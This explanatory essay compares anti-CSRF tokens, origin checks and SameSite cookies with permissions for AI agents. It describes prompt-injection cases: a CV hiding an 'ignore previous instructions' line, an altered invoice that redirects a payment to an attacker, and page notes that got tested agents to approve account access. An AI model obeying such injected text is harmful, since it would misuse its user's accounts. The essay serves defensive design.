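# Anti-CSRF tokens and SameSite cookies as models for per-action permissions for AI agents

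## What is cross-site request forgery, and how does an AI agent with account access resemble the browser it exploits?

In a cross-site request forgery (CSRF) attack, one website makes a visitor's browser send an unwanted request to another website where the visitor is already logged in. The request carries the visitor's login, so the second site may treat it as the visitor's own and, for example, change a password, forward mail or move money. CSRF was among the twenty most exploited security weaknesses of 2007. Web developers have since settled on a few standard defences, chiefly unpredictable tokens in forms, checks on where a request came from, and cookies that browsers leave out of some requests.

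AI agents that work inside a person's accounts have brought back a similar problem. Like a browser, an agent stays logged in, and outsiders can influence what it does with that access. Whether the web's defences can serve as a model for narrower agent permissions depends on how similar the two cases are.

### Cookies and the forged request

HTTP, the protocol browsers and web servers use to communicate, is mostly stateless, meaning that it doesn't link one request to the previous one. Websites link requests with cookies, short strings that a server gives to a browser and the browser sends back with later requests. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), the current draft of the technical standard, gives the example of a "session identifier" named SID with the value 31d4d96e407aad42.

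Suppose that a customer, Alice, logs in to her bank at bank.example. The bank's server checks her password, sends her browser an identifier, and records that the identifier belongs to Alice. Her browser sends the identifier back with every later request, and the server looks it up, so it can show Alice her balance without asking for the password again. This arrangement is called a session, and it can last for days after she leaves the site. Bingler and colleagues suggest two weeks as a typical lifetime for the identifier.

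What decides whether the browser attaches the cookie is mainly the destination of the request. Traditionally, the page that started the request made no difference. There are good reasons for such a rule, since people who follow a link from their webmail to a work site expect to arrive logged in. (SameSite, a later addition to cookies, lets a site ask for stricter treatment.)

The rule becomes dangerous because a web page may send requests to any address. A page at attacker.example can contain a form addressed to the bank's transfer page, with the payee and amount already filled in, and a script that submits it when the page loads. If Alice opens this page while logged in to her bank, her browser sends the transfer request with her cookie attached. The attack works without the attacker ever learning the cookie's value. *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell,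 2008) includes a similar form aimed at Google's login page, which submits itself into an invisible frame so that the visitor sees nothing. The attacker needs a domain name, a certificate and a web server, which Barth and colleagues price at $10 in total.

Their historical example is an attack on Gmail that Petko Petkov published in September 2007. If a victim visited a malicious page while logged in to Gmail, the page posted a form to Gmail that added a mail filter to the victim's account. The filter forwarded matching messages to the attacker. It would keep doing so even after Google fixed the bug, because it was by then an ordinary account setting.

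According to Barth and colleagues, an attacker used this weakness against the designer David Airey in November 2007 and took over the domain davidairey.com by intercepting the registrar's emails for confirming changes. In *Google’s Gmail security failure leaves my business sabotaged*, Airey described finding two filters in his account that forwarded anything connected with transfer-approval.com to an unfamiliar Yahoo address and deleted the original.

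The Gmail vulnerability is well established, but its role in the theft of Airey's domain is uncertain. Barth and colleagues add in a footnote that Airey "later repudiated this incident". In *Gmail security and recent phishing activity* (2008), Google confirmed that it received a report of a CSRF bug in September 2007 and fixed it worldwide within 24 hours. But it denied that this or any other Gmail bug played a part in a December 2007 domain theft that news stories had linked to the bug. The September fix is hard to reconcile with an exploit in November, though it does not rule out CSRF, since a filter planted before the fix would have survived it.

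### Origin, site and the same-origin policy

Browsers separate websites from one another, but not in a way that prevents this attack. They separate them mainly by origin, which is the combination of a web address's scheme, host name and port (a number that distinguishes services on one machine and is usually left out of the address). WHATWG's *Loading web pages*, a chapter of the standard that defines HTML, calls origins "the fundamental currency of the web's security model". The model treats pages that share an origin as trusted by each other and pages from different origins as potentially hostile.

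The main rule based on origins is the same-origin policy, which prevents a script from one origin from reading content from another. In WHATWG's example, a script on a bank's page tries to examine a charity's page, and the browser raises a security error.

A site is wider than an origin and is roughly a registered domain with all its subdomains. Identifying the registered domain requires a list of "public suffixes", the endings that registries control, such as "com" and "co.uk". The registered domain is the suffix plus the one label to its left, so https://www.bank.example and https://help.bank.example are two origins but one site. Cookies can be shared across origins. Bingler and colleagues point out that every port on a host shares the same cookies, and that a server can extend a cookie to all of its subdomains.

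The same-origin policy stops a page at attacker.example from reading the bank's responses, but not from sending the bank a form. Because a CSRF attacker can't see the responses, they have to know in advance which address handles transfers, what the fields are called and what values the bank will accept. Anti-CSRF tokens make the forgery fail by requiring the request to include a value the attacker can neither guess nor read.

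### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Cookies work well for ordinary browsing, but Bingler and colleagues attribute their failure here to ambient authority, meaning authority that attaches to every request a program makes, without the program specifying what it means to use it for. Cookies encourage websites to separate designation from authorization, so that the web address designates what should happen and the cookie authorizes it. In the forged transfer, the attacker supplied the designation and Alice's browser supplied the authorization, and the bank could not tell that they came from different parties.

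The pattern is older than the web. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to keep statistics in a file in SYSX, the directory where the compiler was stored, so its engineers gave the compiler a licence to write files there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. Because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

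Hardy explains that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, and had no way to specify which one to use. A program like this is called a confused deputy. Someone who lacks its authority gets it to use that authority on their behalf.

The obvious fixes did not work well. The compiler could not refuse file names in other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. Forbidding the name of the billing file was not enough, because SYSX held other sensitive files and might hold more later. The engineers then added a command that let a program declare which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two.

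Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource or operation and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and each customer would give it another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give, and knowing its name would not provide access.

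Bingler and colleagues mention a counterpart for the web, in which a site puts a secret into the web address, so that whoever specifies an action must also supply the authority to perform it. They warn that this doesn't solve every problem. The same principle could in theory produce a permission for an AI agent that covers only one payment to one payee.

### Agents and prompt injection

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that act on computer systems for a person by calling tools in a loop. The person states a task in ordinary language, and the model proposes a step, such as opening a page or searching a mailbox. An ordinary program around the model, called the agent harness, carries out the step and returns the result. The model then proposes the next step. In an agentic browser, the tools let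 the model read pages and, in many products, click and type while logged in as the user.

This arrangement is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction, against its user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden an instruction in their CV to ignore previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate has no access to the recruiter's system and needs none, because the recruiter gives the model the CV.

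SQL injection is a comparable problem in older software. An attacker types a database command into a field meant for a name or an address, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by marking the field's contents as data, which the database will then never run. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix. A model predicts what comes next in a single stream of text, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between the instructions and the documents in that stream. Developers can train a model to give priority to its user, or mark which passages are data, but these measures only lower the risk, so David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". This is a judgement about how present models work, not a proof, but it means that anyone who would rely on the model alone to refuse malicious instructions has to justify doing so.

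A further difficulty is that users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds while working. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarize an issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and sensibly summarizes both. Tool documentation is also meant to change what an agent does. In their view, a useful adjustment differs from an attack in where the text came from and how much it changes the agent's behavior. A browser can usually identify where a script on a web page came from, since most scripts load from an explicit address, and the same-origin policy then limits what the script can read. Agents have no equally reliable record of who wrote each sentence they read.

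### How far the agent resembles the browser

Suppose Alice now has a plumber's invoice for £120. She is logged in to bank.example and asks her agent to pay it. To do this, the agent has to open the invoice, which is a page on the plumber's website, and then fill in the bank's transfer form. But an attacker has added a line to the invoice page saying that the plumber has changed banks and that the total, with late fees, is now £920. The line also gives the number of an account that the attacker controls. If the model follows the altered invoice, the bank receives an order to pay the attacker £920, sent with Alice's valid cookie.

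| | Hardy's compiler | Alice's browser under CSRF | Alice's agent under prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing authority | Licence to write files in SYSX | Session cookie for bank.example | The same cookie, in the browser the agent operates |
| The outsider's contribution | The name of the billing file | A finished form with payee and amount | A sentence about payee and amount |
| What the check covers | Whether the compiler may write in SYSX | Whether the cookie belongs to a logged-in customer | Whether the cookie belongs to a logged-in customer |
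| What the check misses | Whose purpose the write serves | Which page composed the request | Whether Alice or the invoice page chose the payee |

Experiments with real agents show the same division between authority and designation. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested browser agents in a signed-in session. A two-sentence note on a page could lead an agent to approve a third party's access to the user's account, or to register a web address where the service would send notifications. The session supplied the authority, the page designated the request, and nothing compared the two when the agent acted. When Hossen told the model that only the user's task could authorize such access, 7 of 10 attacks on the approval screen still succeeded.

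A server can have even less information about the origin of a request when several agents share the work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent only to summarize the invoices in an inbox. A message in the inbox requests a payment. The first agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the read-only restriction. The payment service then receives a valid credential, so it can identify the caller, but it can't detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

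There is some disagreement about how well Hardy's term fits agents. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data through web requests, argues that a classical deputy cannot tell which of its masters it is serving, while an agent cannot tell what its one master meant. Alice's case supports this distinction. She asked for a payment, and the agent was right to use her authority to make one, but the payee and the amount were wrong.

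The most important difference, however, is that an agent may follow instructions written in a page's prose, whereas a browser only displays them. To forge a £920 transfer through a browser, an attacker has to write a working form with the bank's exact address and field names. An agent that acts on a sentence asking for the £920 can find the bank's form and work out the fields on its own, so the attacker no longer needs to know how the bank's website works.

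A general permission to make payments would not have protected Alice, since the attacker's transfer is also a payment. The permission would have had to specify the plumber's account and the sum of £120. Alice gave the agent the sum, but the agent had to read the invoice page to find the account number.

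## How do anti-CSRF tokens work, and what does a valid one prove?

A forged transfer request reaches Alice's bank with her real cookie and valid form fields, so the bank needs other evidence that the request came from its own pages. MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, part of Mozilla's reference site for web developers, notes that the attack works only if the attacker can predict everything in the request except the cookie. The bank prevents this with an anti-CSRF token, an unpredictable value that it puts in its own pages. It rejects any request for a change, such as a transfer, that arrives without the token.

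### How a site issues and checks a token

The most direct design is the synchronizer token. When Alice opens the bank's transfer form, the server generates a long random value, the token, and saves it in its record of her session. It also puts the token in a hidden form field, which the browser doesn't display but submits along with the payee and the amount. When a transfer request arrives, the server uses Alice's cookie to find her session and makes the transfer only if the submitted token matches the saved one. It should also reject a request with no token, according to PortSwigger's *How to prevent CSRF vulnerabilities*.

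A forged form from attacker.example would still arrive with Alice's cookie, but the attacker doesn't know what to put in the hidden field.

The protection depends on the token arriving by a route that the browser doesn't fill in automatically. In *Where We Stand (or Fall)* (2021), Likaj, Khodayari and Pellegrino found that Vert.x-Web, a Java framework for building websites, didn't meet this condition. It kept one copy of the token in the session and another in a cookie, then compared those two copies without checking the form. Browsers attach cookies to forged requests too, so the check always succeeded.

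With synchronizer tokens, the server has to store a value for every session. The double-submit cookie avoids this. The server generates a random value and gives the browser two copies, one as a cookie and one for the form to send back. When the form arrives, the server compares the two copies. The attacker's page can make Alice's browser send the cookie, but it can't read the cookie, so it can't put the same value in the form.

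This design fails if the attacker can write the cookie. Any host under bank.example can set a cookie for the whole domain, so an attacker who takes over an old blog at blog.bank.example can set the cookie to a value they choose and put the same value in the forged form, making the two copies match. Barth and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the victim's network connection can also overwrite the cookie, even if the whole site uses encrypted connections.

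Signing the token lets the server recognize values it issued, but Valsorda explains in *Cross-Site Request Forgery* that an attacker can get around this by logging in to the site with their own account, collecting a properly signed token and planting it in the victim's browser. A site can prevent this by tying each token to one session, or by giving the cookie a name that starts with "__Host-", which tells browsers not to let other subdomains set it.

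An HMAC token does the latter. An HMAC (hash-based message authentication code) is a short code computed from a message and a secret key, and nobody without the key can feasibly produce the right code for a new message. Y-Security's *Cross-Site Request Forgery Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a copy of the official guidance from OWASP, a nonprofit organization for software security, gives a recipe that amounts to this:

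token = n, HMAC(k, session id, n)

Here n is a random value that the server generates for the token, k is a key that only the bank's servers hold, and the session id identifies Alice's current session. The server puts n and the code into the page. When a request arrives, the server takes n from the submitted token and the session id from its own session data, recomputes the code and compares it with the one in the request. The server has to store k, but it doesn't need to store a list of tokens. If the attacker plants a token from their own session, the check fails because Alice's session id is different.

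Barth and colleagues note that any of a site's servers can check a token as long as they share the key, and that someone who learns a token can't work out the session identifier from it. Some sites instead use the session identifier itself as the token. Users occasionally email a page to someone or upload it with a bug report, and anyone who reads a page from one of these sites could then take over the session.

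### Guessing the token and reading it

All of these designs rely on the attacker being unable to guess or read the token. Guessing is the easier of the two to rule out. Acunetix, a security company, recommends tokens of at least 128 bits, which allows 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible values. An attacker who tried a billion values a second for a whole two-week session would have roughly a 1 in 3 × 10²³ chance of success. A real attack would be far slower, because each guess has to go through Alice's browser to pick up her cookie.

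These odds apply only if the tokens are random. Likaj and colleagues list earlier products that derived tokens from the time or a user's identifier, which an attacker can narrow down. The frameworks they examined generally did not have this flaw.

Keeping the token unreadable is harder. The same-origin policy stops a script at attacker.example from reading the bank's form, but a site can leak the token in other ways. Valsorda writes that the defence "turns a cross-origin forgery problem into a cross-origin leak problem".

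Barth and colleagues describe one such leak in NoForge, a tool that added tokens to existing sites automatically. It appended the user's token to every link on a page, including links to other websites. On a forum, anyone who posted a link to their own server would have received the token of each person who clicked on it. Putting the token in links within the site is also risky, because it becomes part of the address of the page that opens, and browsers often send that address to the next site the visitor goes to. OWASP therefore advises keeping tokens out of web addresses.

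A site can also switch off the same-origin policy's protection by accident. Likaj and colleagues found this in Play, another Java framework, which has an optional module for sharing data between origins. The module's default settings let any origin read the site's responses, even those to requests that carried the user's cookies. An attacker's page could then fetch the form, read the token and submit a forged request with it.

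A subtler leak comes from data compression. In the BREACH attack, an attacker makes the victim's browser request a page many times, each time including a guess at part of the token, which the site repeats in the page. The attacker observes the size of the encrypted responses. Compression removes repetition, so the response is slightly shorter when the guess matches part of the token. The attacker can recover the token piece by piece if it stays the same for long enough. Likaj and colleagues counted 15 frameworks that kept one token for the whole session. Valsorda recommends masking, in which the server scrambles the token differently each time it sends the page and unscrambles it when the browser sends it back.

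### Tokens in web frameworks

Few developers write these defences from scratch, so their quality depends largely on the frameworks. Likaj and colleagues examined the source code of 44 popular frameworks in five programming languages, about 5.5 million lines. They first collected 16 defences against CSRF and 18 threats to those defences from the literature. Tokens were by far the most common choice. The double-submit cookie appeared in 22 frameworks and the synchronizer token in 18, while 12 of the double-submit frameworks also used HMAC tokens.

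Only 11 of the 44 frameworks protected a site by default. Another 17 had a built-in defence that developers had to switch on. The remaining 16 had none, including Express, Flask and Spring, the most popular frameworks for JavaScript, Python and Java. The documentation for most of these 16 recommended a separate library. These counts are for versions from around 2020.

The researchers identified 157 security risks in 37 frameworks. An attacker could exploit 17 of them with one or two requests and without any mistake by the site's developer. The other 140 depended on circumstances such as a weak key or a site that didn't detect a flood of requests. About half of the risks (80) were mistakes in how frameworks checked requests, while only 10 were in how they generated tokens.

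CakePHP, a PHP framework, made one of the worst mistakes. Every web request names a method, such as GET for fetching a page or POST for submitting a form, and CakePHP checked tokens only for methods that normally change data. It also let the sender replace a request's method with another word, so an attacker could replace POST with a made-up word and CakePHP would carry out the request without checking the token.

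Skipping the check for GET requests was common, and 25 frameworks did so. This is reasonable under the rules of HTTP, because a GET request shouldn't change anything. But some sites break the rule, and then an attacker doesn't need a form. MDN gives the example of a page with an image whose address is a bank's URL for transferring money. The browser makes the transfer when it tries to load the image.

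When Likaj and colleagues reported that several frameworks accepted weak secret keys, the CakePHP and Vert.x-Web teams fixed the problem, but the Flask and Express teams questioned whether they were responsible for the keys that site developers chose.

Even with a sound framework, the site's developer typically has to add the token to every form, which Valsorda considers the main drawback of tokens. Willison (2026) calls tokens "something of a pain to work with" and describes replacing them in Datasette, a tool for publishing data, with a check on a header that browsers add to requests.

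### One token per session or one per request

An anti-CSRF token may be reusable, though some advice gives the impression that it works only once. *Security Analysis of Web Applications Based on Gruyere* (2025), which examines a deliberately vulnerable practice site, recommends a unique token for each session and form submission. MDN notes that if the token changes every time, an attacker who discovers a used one can't replay the request.

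Most tokens, however, are reusable. In the 2021 study, 30 of the 39 frameworks with token defences let an attacker reuse a leaked token until it expired. Six issued a token for each request and cancelled it after use. Three others tried something similar, but an attacker could get around it. The paper's introduction says instead that only one framework issued a unique token per request, and Likaj and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

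OWASP's current advice on whether to issue CSRF tokens per session or per request is not entirely consistent. Its cheat sheet allows either and calls per-request tokens more secure, because an attacker has less time to use a stolen one. But the same cheat sheet's instructions for HMAC tokens say that renewing the token for each request adds little security and makes the site worse to use. They also advise against putting an expiry time in the token, on the grounds that "A CSRF Token is not an access token."

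Considering how the attacker got the token helps reconcile the two statements. A single-use token that leaked once, for example through a server log, would probably be useless by the time the attacker found it, whereas a per-session token might work for days. But if the attacker can read the bank's pages at any time, they can read each new token too, and frequent renewal achieves very little.

The inconvenience to users is more certain. Suppose the bank keeps one valid token for Alice and replaces it after every request. She pays the plumber, then presses the Back button to add a reference she forgot. Her browser may show the old form with the old token, so when she submits it, the bank rejects the request and may record an attempted attack. A similar problem occurs if Alice opens the transfer form in one tab and her account settings in another, because the second page can replace the token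 that the first one needs. Invicti, a security company, warns that users can't have the same application open in several tabs under this scheme and that generating so many tokens may slow the server down. It still suggests per-request tokens for sites that need very strong protection, as a bank might.

A server could allow several tokens at once and delete each one after use. Slim, a PHP framework, allowed several tokens but didn't delete them after use. It kept them until its storage was full, so an attacker could use the same token repeatedly.

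HMAC tokens are especially hard to make single-use because the server keeps no record of the tokens it has issued or received. Each token has a different n, but a token that arrives twice passes the check both times. To reject the second request, the server would have to store every used n at least until the session ended, and avoiding that kind of record was the main reason for using an HMAC.

### Login CSRF and the pre-session

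Tokens that depend on a session don't protect the login page, where no session exists yet. Barth and colleagues drew attention to an attack that exploits this, which they called login CSRF. The attacker's page submits the site's login form with the attacker's own username and password. The site sends back a session cookie, which logs the victim's browser in to the attacker's account.

This can harm the victim even though the attacker gains no access to the victim's account, because the victim may not notice the change and enter private information. Barth and colleagues describe a search engine that saves the victim's searches in the attacker's search history, where the attacker can read them later. In another example, a dishonest merchant sends a customer to PayPal to pay, then silently logs the customer in to the merchant's own PayPal account. When the customer adds a credit card to pay,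 it is saved to the merchant's account.

To protect the login form with a token, the site needs a pre-session. The site gives the browser a temporary identifier when the login page first loads, and ties the token to that identifier. The attacker's form doesn't contain the right token, so the forged login fails. OWASP says the site should destroy the pre-session after a successful login and create a new session with a new identifier. Otherwise an attacker might plant a known identifier in Alice's browser, wait for her to log in and then use it to enter her account.

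Tokens on the rest of the site don't make up for a missing one at login. Once the customer is in the merchant's PayPal account, the customer submits the form for adding a card with a valid token, because PayPal served that form to that session. The token ties the request to the session, no matter whose account the session belongs to.

### Scripts inside the site

Cross-site scripting (XSS) defeats tokens more completely. Many sites display text their users write, such as comments or profiles. If a site fails to remove code from this text, an attacker can post a script that runs in the browser of everyone who opens the page. Because the script is part of the site's own page, it has the site's origin, and the same-origin policy lets it read whatever the site shows the user.

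The script can then open the transfer form in the background, copy the token from the hidden field and submit the form with a new payee. Neither per-request tokens nor HMAC tokens prevent this, because the script can fetch a fresh per-request token and the server itself computed the HMAC code.

OWASP's *How CSRFGuard Works*, the documentation for a tool that adds tokens to websites, describes how the first MySpace worm used an XSS flaw to get past a similar defence on profile changes and update users' profiles. Barth and colleagues put XSS outside the scope of CSRF defences because it can bypass them, and say that a site has to defend against both.

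### What a valid token proves

If a site checks its tokens properly and none have leaked, a valid token proves that the sender of the request could read a page the site served to this session. For ordinary websites, this is strong evidence that the request came from one of the site's own pages, since other sites can't read those pages.

A valid token doesn't prove who chose the action, the amount or the payee. The HMAC formula's only inputs are a key, a session identifier and a random value. The token in Alice's transfer form is equally valid whether the form sends £120 to the plumber or £920 to the attacker. If the bank uses one token per session, the same token is also valid on the form that changes her email address.

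Invicti describes a narrower design, in which the server combines a secret value with the name of the form, such as post.php, so that the token works only on that form. This would stop someone from using a transfer token to change an email address, but the token would still be valid for any payee and amount. To restrict those too, the server would have to include them when it computes the token.

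Client-side CSRF exploits this limit. In OWASP's example, a site's own script decides what to load by reading the part of the web address after the # sign. An attacker sends the victim a link to the real site, with a request's method and destination written after the #. The script attaches the victim's token and sends that request. The token and cookie are genuine and the request comes from the site's own page, even though the attacker chose what it does. Unlike XSS, this attack doesn't add any code to the site.

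Some defences do try to establish what the user wants. Likaj and colleagues group these separately, and include asking for the password again and requiring a one-time code. OWASP considers both very strong but recommends them only for critical operations, such as money transfers and password changes, because they inconvenience users. None of the frameworks in the 2021 study used either as a CSRF defence.

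## How do origin checks and SameSite cookies decide which requests to trust?

A valid token shows that the sender of a request could read one of the bank's pages. The bank can get similar evidence from Alice's browser, which tracks the page that started each request and reports it in headers, the lines of technical information sent with the request. The browser can also use this information to leave the login cookie out of requests that other sites start, which is the purpose of the SameSite attribute.

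### The Referer header and the 2008 experiment

The oldest of these headers is Referer, a misspelling of "referrer" that became part of the standard. It contains the address of the page that started the request. When Alice submits the bank's transfer form, that address is at bank.example. If a page at attacker.example submits a forged form, the header contains that page's address instead, and the bank can reject the transfer.

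Some requests arrive with no Referer header. Barth and colleagues call a check lenient if it accepts these requests and strict if it rejects them. Lenient checks are easy to get around because an attacker can make the browser omit the header. In 2008, Facebook used a lenient check on its login form. An attacker could redirect a visitor to a page on an FTP server, an older kind of file server, and submit a forged login from there. None of the major browsers sent a Referer from FTP pages, so Facebook accepted the request.

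A strict check prevents this but blocks legitimate users whose Referer header is missing. To find out how many users this affected, Barth and colleagues bought advertisements on two networks in April 2008. The advertisements appeared 283,945 times, to people at 163,767 internet addresses. Each time, the visitor's browser sent a series of requests to two servers in the researchers' laboratory, some over HTTP and others over HTTPS, its encrypted version. The servers recorded whether the header arrived.

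Over HTTP, the header was missing or wrong for roughly 3 to 11% of users, too many for most sites to turn away. Over HTTPS, it was missing or wrong for only 0.05 to 0.22%. Barth and colleagues concluded that strict checking over HTTPS was compatible with 99.9% of the users they observed. At a bank with a million customers, strict checking at those HTTPS rates would still prevent 500 to 2,200 people from making a transfer. The rates also differed between the two advertising networks, so they are only a rough guide to web users in general.

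The experiment also suggested that proxies were removing the header, since the advertisement's script often found the browser's own record of the referring page intact when the header was missing. Companies and internet providers often pass traffic through proxies, which can remove headers from HTTP requests but usually can't alter encrypted requests. Headers also disappeared more often when a request went to a different domain. Barth and colleagues took this as a sign of privacy concerns, since a full address can reveal what someone searched for or the name of a confidential page on a company's internal network.

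### The Origin header

Barth and colleagues therefore proposed the Origin header, which would reveal less. It contains only the origin of the page that started the request, such as https://attacker.example, or the word "null" if the browser can't or won't identify the origin. Under their proposal, browsers would send the header only with POST requests, so it would reveal nothing when a user followed a link.

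In the experiment, a trial version of the header was missing from less than 0.05% of POST requests over HTTP and less than 0.02% over HTTPS. These rates were encouraging, but proxy operators had no reason yet to remove a header that was only a proposal. Barth and colleagues needed just three lines of code to add the check to an existing web firewall.

Browsers have since adopted the Origin header, but Valsorda notes that some sent POST requests without it until about 2020. A server also has to treat requests with the value "null" as coming from another origin. Otherwise, an attacker could set a referrer policy that makes the browser hide the attacking page's origin, and the forged request would pass.

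The server also needs to know its own origin to make the comparison, which can be difficult in practice. The closest match in the request is the Host header, which names the host the browser wanted to reach, but many sites run behind a proxy that changes it. The Host header also leaves out the scheme, so a server that relies on it can't distinguish a page at http://bank.example from one at https://bank.example. An attacker who controls Alice's Wi-Fi can forge the http page, though not the https one.

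### Fetch Metadata

A newer set of headers removes the need for this comparison, because the browser makes it and sends the result. W3C's *Fetch Metadata Request Headers* (2020), a draft from one of the web's main standards bodies, describes headers that tell the server how a request came about. The most useful one against CSRF is Sec-Fetch-Site, which has four possible values. For a request to https://bank.example, they mean the following:

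| Value | What started the request | Example |
|---|---|---|
| same-origin | A page with the same scheme, host and port | The bank's own transfer form |
| same-site | Another origin within the same site | A page at https://help.bank.example |
| cross-site | A page on a different site | A page at https://attacker.example |
| none | The user, directly | A bookmark or an address Alice typed |

Firefox added these headers in version 90. Mozilla (2021) said they let servers distinguish their own application's requests from those of a malicious site open in another tab. Valsorda dates support in all major browsers to 2023. In October 2025, Willison (2025) cited an estimate that 94.18% of users worldwide had a browser that sends Sec-Fetch-Site, with Internet Explorer 11 accounting for much of the rest. Browsers send this header only to HTTPS addresses and to servers on the user's own computer.

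With this header, a web framework can reject forged requests without any tokens. Go (2025), a programming language widely used for web servers, now includes such a check in its standard library under the name CrossOriginProtection. It follows Valsorda's analysis and works in this order:

1. It allows all GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, on the assumption that they don't change anything.
2. If Sec-Fetch-Site is present, it allows "same-origin" and "none" and rejects any other value.
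3. If only Origin is present, it allows the request when the host in that header matches the Host header, and otherwise rejects it.
4. If neither header is present, it allows the request.

Developers can exempt origins they trust or particular addresses on their site. This is sometimes necessary for single sign-on, where people log in to one site with an account from another.

The last step resembles the lenient Referer check that failed at Facebook, but an attacker can't make an up-to-date browser omit both headers from a forged POST request to an HTTPS site. A request with neither header most likely comes from a program that isn't a browser, and such a program doesn't attach Alice's cookie just because a web page contacted the bank. Valsorda warns that some privacy extensions remove the Origin header, which he considers a security flaw in the extensions. This mainly endangers people whose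 browsers don't send Sec-Fetch-Site either.

MDN's shorter example accepts requests whose Sec-Fetch-Site header is "same-origin" or "same-site" and rejects all others, including those without the header. It is therefore stricter than Go with old browsers but more permissive with subdomains. If an attacker took over blog.bank.example, a forged transfer request from there would pass MDN's check but fail Go's.

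Official advice has gradually accepted this approach as a replacement for tokens. Weichselbaum, in *Protect your resources from web attacks with Fetch Metadata*, described it as a strong form of "defense-in-depth", meaning an extra layer behind a site's main protection. MDN now lists it as one of three main defences, alongside tokens and a method that relies on cross-origin permissions. OWASP's cheat sheet used to treat it as an additional layer but now presents it as an alternative to tokens. Edwards, in *A modern approach to preventing CSRF in Go*, gives a "cautious 'yes'" to replacing tokens with Go's check, provided that the site meets several conditions.

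### Strict, Lax and None

With a SameSite cookie, the forged request still reaches the bank, but the browser leaves out Alice's login cookie, so the bank treats the request as coming from someone who isn't logged in. The bank chooses how strict this rule is when it sets the cookie.

Bingler and colleagues define three values for a cookie's SameSite attribute. With Strict, the browser sends the cookie only with requests from the same site. With Lax, it also sends the cookie when a request from another site uses a "safe" method such as GET and is a top-level navigation, which moves a whole tab or window to a new page. With None, the browser sends the cookie whichever site started the request, but it accepts such a cookie only if the site also restricts it to secure connections.

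The table shows which requests to the bank would carry Alice's cookie.

| Request to bank.example | Strict | Lax | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice follows a link on attacker.example | No | Yes | Yes |
| A page at attacker.example submits a POST form in the main window | No | No | Yes |
| A page at attacker.example loads the bank in an iframe (a page displayed inside another page) | No | No | Yes* |
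| An image or script on attacker.example contacts the bank in the background | No | No | Yes* |
| A page at help.bank.example submits a form | Yes | Yes | Yes |

\* Many browsers restrict these "third-party" cookies for privacy reasons and may withhold them anyway.

Strict protects best, but people who follow a link from their webmail to a work site don't arrive logged in. In an example from Bingler and colleagues, the work site doesn't recognize an employee and shows a "not found" error. Refreshing the page doesn't help, because browsers are designed to treat the reload as cross-site too. If the reload sent the cookie, an attacker could lead a user to a page that seemed broken and wait for them to refresh it, which would repeat the attacker's request with the cookie attached.

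One solution is to use two cookies. A Lax cookie lets Alice see her bank account when she arrives from a link, but she needs a Strict cookie to make changes. If the Strict cookie is missing when she tries to make a transfer, the bank asks her to log in again. MDN gives similar advice. This divides Alice's standing authority into permission to read and permission to change things, though the second permission still covers every kind of change.

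Strict also has a less obvious weakness. When Alice follows a link from attacker.example to her bank, the browser withholds the cookie from the request for the bank's page. But once the page has loaded, its scripts and images make same-site requests, which carry the cookie. Bingler and colleagues recommend that a sensitive page return an error if the first request arrives without the cookie, to prevent these later requests.

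### Cookies without a SameSite value

Many sites don't specify a SameSite value for their cookies, so the browser's default matters. Browsers originally sent these cookies with all requests, as if the site had chosen None. *cookie-incrementalism* (West, 2022) proposed treating them as Lax, so that sites would have to choose explicitly to have their cookies sent across sites. Bingler and colleagues include this default in the revised cookie standard.

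The change broke some login systems. The last step of a single sign-on may be a POST request from the login provider's site, and the receiving site may need a cookie it set moments earlier. Lax would withhold that cookie and the login would fail. The revised standard therefore lets browsers use a weaker mode called "Lax-allowing-unsafe", which also sends the cookie with top-level POST requests. This mode applies only to cookies without a SameSite value, and browsers should limit it to recently created ones. Bingler and colleagues suggest an age limit of two minutes or less.

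Chrome began applying Lax by default in 2020, and Edge and other browsers based on Chrome's code followed. Chrome made an exception for cookies less than two minutes old, so a forged form could still work if Alice opened the attacker's page within two minutes of logging in. Firefox and Safari had not adopted Lax as their general default by 2025. Valsorda writes that the rollout "mostly failed" because it broke so many sites, and that the resulting defaults are not effective against CSRF. A site that explicitly sets Lax or Strict avoids both the two-minute exception and the differences between browser defaults.

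The revised standard has taken a long time to complete. Browsers have supported SameSite for years, but the current published standard, RFC 6265, doesn't include it. The IESG, which approves internet standards, accepted the revision on December 2, 2025 (*Protocol Action*, 2025). Only editorial work remained, but the revision was still in final review in July 2026, according to minutes from the HTTP Working Group's session at IETF 126.

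A successor is already under way. Nottingham (2025) described it on the working group's mailing list as "effectively a refactoring". A July 2026 draft by van Kesteren and Hofmann keeps cookies with no SameSite value separate from Lax cookies, so browsers could continue to handle them differently.

### The CORS preflight

Browsers block some cross-site requests before they reach a server's application, but forged form submissions can still get through. The blocking is part of cross-origin resource sharing (CORS), which lets a site relax the same-origin policy for origins it chooses.

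Suppose a script at attacker.example tries to send the bank a transfer in JSON, a common format for structured data. An ordinary web form can't send JSON, so the browser first sends the bank a preflight, a short OPTIONS request that describes the script's request. The browser sends the actual transfer only if the bank's reply permits it. Servers don't give this permission by default, so the transfer never leaves Alice's browser.

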